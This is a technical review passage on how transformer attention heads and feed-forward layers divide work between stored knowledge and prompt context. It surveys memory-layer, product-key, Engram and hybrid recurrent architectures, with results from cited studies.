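Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* but found problems with the prompts. Without the false statement, GPT-2 ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. Over half of the prompts were about cars or computers, and nearly all of these required the model to name a product's maker, which the product's name usually contains, as in "Microsoft Office 2007".

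Ortu and colleagues reported that the first feed-forward layer roughly doubled the true answer's score at the subject, from 0.9 to 1.93 in the second sentence. But where the subject includes the maker's name, the layer may only be strengthening a word already there. For prompts about arts and entertainment, which rarely contain the answer, Dotsinski and colleagues found no strong signal for it at the subject.

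The original prompts also encourage copying because they repeat a sentence almost word for word. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 49.8 per cent of cases without any change to its heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true word, or switching off the one that most favoured the false word, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Either this larger model uses more heads for the task, or projecting onto the vocabulary fails to identify the important ones.

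### Memory heads and context heads

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied groups of heads instead of single ones. Its prompts stated a false capital for a country whose real capital GPT-2 XL and GPT-J could name without the false statement. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking the final position's attention to the false capital made the memorised answer more likely, while blocking its attention to the country's name in the same sentence made that answer less likely. The model was therefore partly using the country's name in the false statement to retrieve the true capital.

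The researchers distinguished memory heads, which support the memorised answer, from context heads, which support the answer in the prompt. To find them, they replaced the country or the false capital with an unknown token and recorded each head's output. They then inserted these outputs into a normal run one head at a time, keeping all other heads fixed, and measured how the two answers' probabilities changed.

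Removing attention heads that work against memory, usually about 5 per cent of all heads, raised the share of memorised answers about capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent on average across eight models. Removing heads that work against the prompt raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. The false statement in the prompt evidently doesn't erase the stored fact, since models give that fact more often once the competing heads are removed.

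Jin and colleagues selected the heads on capitals and then tested them on other relations. The table gives the percentage of memorised answers before and after they removed the heads that work against memory:

| Model | Capitals | Official languages | Countries of cities | Continents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 → 97.9 | 42.2 → 74.4 | 37.2 → 50.9 | 41.5 → 53.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 → 93.3 | 41.5 → 63.3 | 54.0 → 58.9 | 43.2 → 75.1 |
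| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3 → 98.1 | 18.8 → 73.7 | 52.9 → 76.9 | 30.9 → 90.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 60.6 → 86.3 | 1.6 → 71.2 | 26.2 → 47.7 | 5.6 → 11.9 |

They conclude that the heads are universal. But all four relations are geographical, and Yu's memory head, which promotes geographical words, failed outside geography. The evidence is broader for the heads that affect how the model uses the prompt. Removing some of them raised GPT-2 XL's score on general questions with retrieved passages from 45.6 to 52.2 per cent.

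Attention heads may also not divide neatly into two groups. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports heads that contribute to both answers at once. Fouilhé and colleagues say its results also show that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found a single direction in a model's activations that helps determine whether the model follows the prompt or its prior knowledge. A head's role could therefore depend on a signal from elsewhere in the model.

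### Does a memory head store the answer?

Suppose a memory head reads the stream vector $x_s$ at "Poland" with attention weight $a$. Ignoring the last rescaling, it changes the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London" by

$$\alpha\, a\,(x_s W_V W_O)\cdot(e_{\text{Warsaw}} - e_{\text{London}})$$

Changing $\alpha$ has the same effect whether $x_s$ already contains Warsaw or the OV map turns Poland into Warsaw, so we can't distinguish these cases by scaling or removing the head.

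Because the stream is a sum and the OV map is linear, the head's output splits into parts that come from the token's embedding $x_s^{0}$, the output $A$ of earlier attention heads and the output $F$ of earlier feed-forward layers, again ignoring rescaling:

$$x_s W_V W_O = x_s^{0} W_V W_O + A\,W_V W_O + F\,W_V W_O$$

If the first term favours "Warsaw", the association is in the head or the embeddings. If the last term does, the head depends on the feed-forward layers.

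A causal version of this test would replace $F$ at "Poland" with the feed-forward output from a prompt about Japan, and leave the embedding and the attention weights unchanged. A head should still write "Warsaw" if it turns the embedding of Poland into Warsaw, but "Tokyo" if it passes on what the feed-forward layers supply.

A result of "Tokyo" would still not show whether $F$ contains the capital or only a code for the country. To find out, researchers could remove the information about the capital from $F$ and keep what identifies the country. If the head still wrote the capital, the head itself would have to store the link between the country and its capital.

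None of the three main studies of conflict prompts describes these tests. Yu and colleagues and Ortu and colleagues intervened only on attention. Jin and colleagues came closest when they switched off the feed-forward output of five neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. This strongly affected the model's answer in the early layers but had little or no effect in the late layers.

The early layers mattered for answers from the prompt as well as for memorised ones. Since the weights don't contain the false capital as an answer to the question, these layers must do something besides storing the fact, such as helping the model recognise names. A more informative test would check whether the model switches to the false capital when the feed-forward layers at the country's name are turned off, but Jin and colleagues measured only how much the original answer's probability changed. In the small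 model that Chen and colleagues trained, removing one feed-forward layer did make the model give the answer from the prompt, but the stored association in that model was a single noise token.

For prompts without a conflict, Geva and colleagues showed that late attention heads depend on what earlier layers add to the subject's vector, but their test replaced attention and feed-forward outputs together.

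Other studies give feed-forward layers a more direct role in the conflict. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, found that attention favoured what the image showed while feed-forward layers reinforced what the model had learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments by Sun and colleagues in which feed-forward layers overwrote information from the prompt with stored knowledge. Jin's result for late layers suggests the opposite, at least for capitals in GPT-2 XL. These findings all concern which answer a layer promotes, so they don't show where the model first retrieved it.

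### When the answer needs both sources

The prompt and the weights can also each supply part of the information needed for an answer. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie →", the model has to infer from the examples that the relation is nationality, then recall Curie's nationality from its weights.

In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) analysed this task in a transformer with one attention head. They built a feed-forward layer that stores all the facts, froze it, and trained only the attention. The model first outputs the relation and then uses it to find the answer.

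In one example, Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. The prompt pairs Jack with Boston and Alice with New York, and the model has to give Bob's city. If the head gives all four tokens equal weight, their sum is the same whichever city is paired with each person, so the feed-forward layer can't distinguish a list of birthplaces from a list of workplaces.

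The trained head solves this by giving both tokens of one pair the weight $p_1$ and both tokens of the other pair $p_2$. The feed-forward layer squares its dot products, so each stored pair of a person and a city supports its relation in proportion to the square of the total weight on the two tokens. The scores are

$$\text{born in: } (2p_1)^2 + (2p_2)^2, \qquad \text{worked in: } 2(p_1+p_2)^2$$

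and the difference is $2(p_1-p_2)^2$. With weights of 0.25 each, the two relations tie. With 0.3 and 0.2, "born in" wins by 0.52 to 0.50, and a sufficiently sharp softmax turns this small lead into a confident choice. In the second step, the head reads "Bob" together with "born in", and the feed-forward layer returns Chicago.

Training on as few as eight sequences often gave high accuracy. Huang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the number of training sequences needed grows only polylogarithmically with the number of stored facts. So a model can learn to use its stored facts from far fewer examples than it would need to see every fact again. A similar attention pattern appeared when the feed-forward layer had learned the facts in training instead of having them built in.

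This model divides the work much as the common account does, but the facts were put in its feed-forward layer by design, and it was trained to name the relation before answering. Its attention also doesn't fit the claim that heads retrieve by similarity, because in the theorem the attention weights depend only on the tokens' positions. Training without this restriction led to the same solution.

In full language models, the outputs of a few heads seem to represent the relation. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) averages the outputs of selected heads over many prompts with examples of the same task, then adds the sum of these averages to the residual stream in a new prompt. This improves the model's answers, and in GPT-J about ten heads gave most of the benefit on most tasks. An average over other prompts contains no information about the new subject, so the rest of the model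 has to supply the specific answer.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared such heads across two kinds of task. When the examples called for stored knowledge, the same few heads were consistently important. When the answer was in the prompt, the important heads were less concentrated, and in all but one model they were different heads.

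## Architectures that separate stored facts from attention

If feed-forward layers store facts and attention heads retrieve information from the prompt, designers should be able to replace either one with a component built only for that job. A purpose-built memory should help most with factual questions, and a model with little attention should be worse mainly at retrieval from the prompt. Researchers have built models of both kinds, and one that uses a single component for both jobs.

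### Moving the feed-forward layer into attention

The merged design comes from Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*. Their all-attention network has no feed-forward layers. Each head has extra keys and values that are weights, called persistent vectors, alongside the keys and values it computes from the text. Leaving out position terms, the head adds up

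$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j + \sum_{u=1}^{N} b_{i,u}\, m_u, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j} + \sum_{u=1}^{N} b_{i,u} = 1$$

where the $v_j$ are values from the text and the $m_u$ are the persistent values. One softmax sets all the weights, so the text and the stored values compete. A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on a name in the text has only 0.1 left for everything it has stored. An ordinary feed-forward layer has no such limit.

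The network predicted text almost as well as an ordinary transformer with more parameters. On two collections of 100 million characters from Wikipedia, a version with 114 million parameters scored 0.98 and 1.08 bits per character (lower is better), compared with 0.98 and 1.07 for an ordinary transformer with 209 million. These tests measure how well a model predicts the next character, so they are weak evidence of how well it stores facts.

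Two variants of the network are relevant to the exclusivity claim. In one, half the heads could attend only to the text and the other half only to the persistent vectors. It did worse than the original, in which every head could attend to both, but it also left half its persistent vectors unused. In the other, each head used separate softmaxes for the text and the persistent vectors. It also did worse than the original, despite having the same number of parameters. Keeping the two jobs apart was therefore a disadvantage, at least in this network.

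### Finding the right key among a million

An ordinary feed-forward layer compares its input with the key of every neuron, which would be far too slow for a memory with a million keys. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, found a way to avoid most of the comparisons. With $1{,}024^2$, or 1,048,576, stored values, the lookup works as follows:

1. The layer computes a query of length 512 from the stream vector and cuts it into two halves.
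2. It compares the first half with 1,024 short keys and the second half with another 1,024. Every combination of one short key from each set is the full key of one stored value.
3. It keeps the 32 best short keys from each set, which leaves $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ combinations.
4. It scores each combination by adding the scores of its two halves, and keeps the best 32.
5. A softmax turns these 32 scores into weights, and the layer returns the weighted sum of the 32 values.

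The search is exact. If a short key isn't among the best 32 in its set, 32 others would score higher with the same partner, so no combination containing it can be among the best 32.

Comparing the query with every full key would take about 537 million multiplications ($1{,}048{,}576 \times 512$). The two searches over short keys take about 524,000 ($2 \times 1{,}024 \times 256$), which is 1,024 times fewer. Scoring the combinations takes another 1,024 additions.

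Lample and colleagues trained transformers on 28 billion words of news. In a 12-layer model, replacing one feed-forward layer with a product-key memory lowered perplexity from 17.7 to 15.6. A 24-layer model without a memory reached only 16.0 and ran at little more than half the speed. In a six-layer model, the memory helped most in layer 5 and least in layer 1. Lample and colleagues suspect that the memory needs a more abstract input than token embeddings. Their explanation fits the tracing experiments, in which attention first had to combine the tokens of a name.

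### Memory layers and factual questions

Five years later, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta scaled this design up to 128 billion memory parameters in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024). They replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers that share one pool of keys and values. The first four models in the table need about the same computation per token, and each was trained on a trillion tokens. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, while PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

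| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| Memory layers, 1 million values | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory layers, 64 million values | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, two trillion tokens | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

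Memory layers improved performance on factual questions much more than on common-sense questions, as the storage claim predicts. With the largest memory, a small model came close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA using a tenth of the training computation.

The advantage over the mixture of experts is harder to interpret because the researchers trained the mixture with one routing method and tested it with another, which may have lowered its scores. They also tested PEER, a design that uses product keys to pick individual neurons instead of stored values. It scored 12.3 on Natural Questions and 42.5 on TriviaQA, nearly as high as the memory layers. The benefit may therefore come from choosing among many small pieces, whether memory values or neurons.

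With an 8-billion-parameter base model and 64 billion memory parameters, the pattern was less clear. After training on a trillion tokens, adding memory raised the score on TriviaQA from 63.6 to 68.2 and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 59.7 to 63.0. The score on one programming test rose by 1.8 points, while the score on another fell by 2.0. Both models used the same amount of computation, but the one with memory had about nine times as many parameters. Its lead on MMLU had been 8.8 points after 200 billion tokens, and Berges and colleagues suggest that memory layers help a model learn facts faster.

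Replacing too many feed-forward layers with memory layers made the model worse. Its prediction error fell from 2.11 with one memory layer to 2.06 with the best placement of three, but returned to 2.11 with six. The error on TriviaQA answers also rose, from 7.20 with three to 7.73 with six. All memory layers share one pool, so the six-layer version had no more memory than the three-layer version, but it had three fewer feed-forward layers. Placement explains some of the difference, because other arrangements of three layers had errors of 7.54 and 7.64 on TriviaQA. Still, feed-forward layers seem to do something that a lookup memory doesn't.

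### Looking up names by their tokens

Engram, the lookup memory in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, uses the most recent tokens to compute which table rows to read, instead of searching for a similar key. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple", then takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens at each position. A fixed formula, called a hash function, converts each sequence into row numbers in large tables. Each sequence gets one row from each of eight tables, because different sequences may share a row in one table but rarely in all of them.

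The rows together form a vector $e$. Apart from some rescaling and a short filter over neighbouring positions, the layer adds to the stream

$$\alpha\, W_V e, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{x \cdot W_K e}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the current stream vector and $\sigma$ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. After "Princess of Wales", for example, the tables return the same vector in every text, and the gate $\alpha$ can suppress it if it doesn't suit the context. The lookup needs an exact match, so Engram isn't strictly an associative memory. It uses similarity only in the gate.

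To compare Engram with ordinary experts, the researchers trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 routed experts per layer. The other had 55 and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for Engram tables. They also trained a small model without experts and another Engram model with larger tables. All four models use 3.8 billion parameters per token.

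| Test | No experts, 4.1 billion | Experts only, 26.7 billion | Experts and Engram, 26.7 billion | Larger Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
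| MATH (competition mathematics) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

At equal size, the model with Engram scored 5.0 points higher on BBH, a reasoning test, than the model without it, but only 1.9 and 0.2 points higher on the two purely factual tests. The claim that feed-forward layers store facts doesn't predict a large factual gain here, because the experts that Engram replaced were feed-forward networks. If those experts also store facts, both models have about the same capacity for them.

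The first two columns of scores provide a better test, because the experts add 22.6 billion feed-forward parameters without adding computation per token. TriviaQA rose by 15.8 points, as expected if feed-forward layers store facts. But GSM8K rose by 22.9, so the extra parameters did more than store facts. Similarly, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2025) report that in *MIDUS*, their method for enlarging trained Llama models, memory layers work better than duplicated feed-forward layers on mathematics, long texts and general tests.

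Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to Engram reducing the work done by the early layers. They cite an analysis of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in an ordinary model, where the vector at "Wales" represents the country in the first three layers and does not represent Diana until layer 6. A lookup table can supply the name in one step. As evidence, they found that the vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the experts-only model.

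Engram also helped with retrieval from the prompt. The researchers took versions of both models with equal prediction error and trained them further on long texts. When asked for several items hidden in a long text, the Engram model found 97.0 per cent and the other model 84.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that attention heads no longer had to combine neighbouring tokens and could attend to distant ones instead. If so, the tables handled some of the computation otherwise done by attention, as well as some of that done by the feed-forward layers.

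But the tables could not replace the experts entirely. With total size fixed, prediction error was lowest when the tables received 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that the model does not use for a given token, and it rose when they received more. In a 12-layer model, a single Engram module worked best in layer 2, much earlier than the product-key memory. The early position makes sense because Engram finds its rows from the tokens themselves and needs earlier layers only to set the gate.

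### Turning Engram off

Switching Engram off in the trained model gives the most direct evidence that it stores facts. The model then kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on factual tests, with TriviaQA the lowest, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram's tables are the model's main store of knowledge.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Each lookup covers at most three tokens, so the subject and relation of a question often don't fit into a single lookup. The tables, like the early layers in the tracing experiments, might supply facts about Diana or only identify her, and switching them off would damage factual answers in both cases. The rest of the network was also trained with the tables' output. The researchers acknowledge that removing it may add noise, so they concentrate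 on the tests at the two extremes.

Even if Engram stores the facts, this wouldn't show that feed-forward layers store them in an ordinary transformer. Cheng and colleagues trained the whole model with the tables in place, so the other parts could have learned different functions than they would have without the tables. Removing a component raises the same problem. Sukhbaatar's network works without feed-forward layers, but this doesn't show that those layers normally read the prompt.

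A more informative experiment would replace one feed-forward layer in a trained model with a lookup memory and train only the memory to reproduce the layer's output. If the memory also matched the layer's output on new texts, the original layer would at least behave like a lookup. Kim and colleagues start from trained models, but they add memory layers to the existing feed-forward layers and continue training.

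### Which layers retrieve when attention is scarce

Hybrid models can be used to test the idea that attention heads retrieve information by similarity. They replace most attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. In Nvidia's Nemotron-H, for example, only four of the 28 layers that move information between positions use attention.

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) examined which layers retrieve information from the prompt, using questions that need two lookups. For example, a story states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, and the model has to say where the ball is. The model must first find Alice's name, then use it as the key to find her location.

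The researchers copied the stream vector at the final token from a run on one story into a run on another. In the first story, row 14 of the list of facts puts Alice in the office. In the second, row 14 puts Bob in the kitchen, and a different row puts Alice in the garden. The copied vector should favour "office" if it already contains the answer, "garden" if it contains Alice as a key, and "kitchen" if it contains only the row number. Repeating the copy at each layer shows where the vector changes from containing the key to containing the answer.

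In all 12 models tested, which included hybrids and ordinary transformers, the largest step from key to answer occurred at a layer with attention. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95 per cent of the change, and eight heads in the last attention layer reproduced nearly all of the effect of the copied key. Recurrent layers helped carry the key to the attention layer. Kale and colleagues also cite Michalak and Abreu (2025), who found that switching off a hybrid's attention heads removed its ability to retrieve and that the recurrent layers did not compensate.

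The match depends partly on content. In Nemotron-H, when the key and the row number pointed to different places, the key's place ranked first among seven candidates in 39 per cent of cases, compared with the 14 per cent expected by chance. The vector also carried some information about the row.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Between two and eight recurrent layers follow the last attention layer in these hybrids. Many are of a type called Mamba-2, whose output at the final token is

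$$y = \sum_{s} \gamma_s\,(c \cdot b_s)\, x_s$$

where $b_s$ and $x_s$ are the key and value written at token $s$, $c$ is the current query, and $\gamma_s$ shrinks as later tokens arrive. This is the linear associative memory with gradual forgetting, so in principle these layers can look up Alice themselves.

To test this, Kale and colleagues replaced the memories of these layers with memories from another prompt. They used two versions of that prompt, identical except that Alice and Bob swapped places between the kitchen and the garden. In four of seven hybrids, the memory from the version with Alice in the kitchen made "kitchen" more likely. In Nemotron-H, it multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7 on average, and the effect appeared in all 200 stories. Swapping the places of two people unrelated to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06.

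This effect is usually too small to change the answer. If "garden" were 50 times as likely as "kitchen" before the exchange, it would still be about 19 times as likely afterwards. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the share of stories in which the altered memory determined Nemotron-H's top answer rose by 22 percentage points.

These layers also find the place by its key. When the researchers rearranged the rows so that the key and the row pointed to different places, the answer moved towards the key's place in both models they tested. Attention heads are therefore not the only components that can retrieve information from the prompt by content.

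It is unclear why only some hybrids do this. Nvidia's Nano-9B-v2 does, but Nano-12B-v2, the model Nvidia derived it from, does not. Nemotron-H did so for places but not for room numbers. The result also shows what recurrent layers learn in a model with little attention, which may differ from what other layers do in an ordinary transformer.

### Storing only the surprising tokens

Lufkin and colleagues divide the work within a single layer. Their hybrid associative memory gives every token to a recurrent memory and stores exact keys and values, as attention does, only for some of them. Before adding a token with key $k$ and value $v$, the layer checks what the recurrent memory $S$ already returns for that key:

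$$e = 1 - \cos(Sk,\, v)$$

It stores the token exactly if this error exceeds a threshold in every head. Suppose the memory contains only the fact that France's capital is Paris. A second mention of the same pair has an error of 0, so the layer doesn't store it again. Japan's key overlaps with France's, so the memory returns a weak version of Paris for Japan. If the values for Paris and Tokyo are at right angles, the error is 1 and the layer stores the pair of Japan and Tokyo.

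The researchers trained models with about 800 million parameters and set the hybrid layer to keep half the tokens. When a small network learned which tokens to keep, the hybrid model averaged 49.1 on general language tests, compared with 48.8 for an ordinary transformer, 48.4 for a model that alternates recurrent and attention layers, and 47.2 for a purely recurrent model.

Retrieval from long texts depended strongly on how the layer chose which tokens to store exactly. When the models had to find one labelled item among several in 16,000 tokens of text, the version with a fixed error threshold succeeded 15 per cent of the time, the version with the learned choice 69 per cent, and the alternating model 77 per cent. The network that makes the learned choice receives only the current token's vector, not the recurrent memory's error. So a model can retrieve well while storing only half its tokens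 exactly, but the tokens that its recurrent memory predicts worst don't seem to be the best ones to keep.
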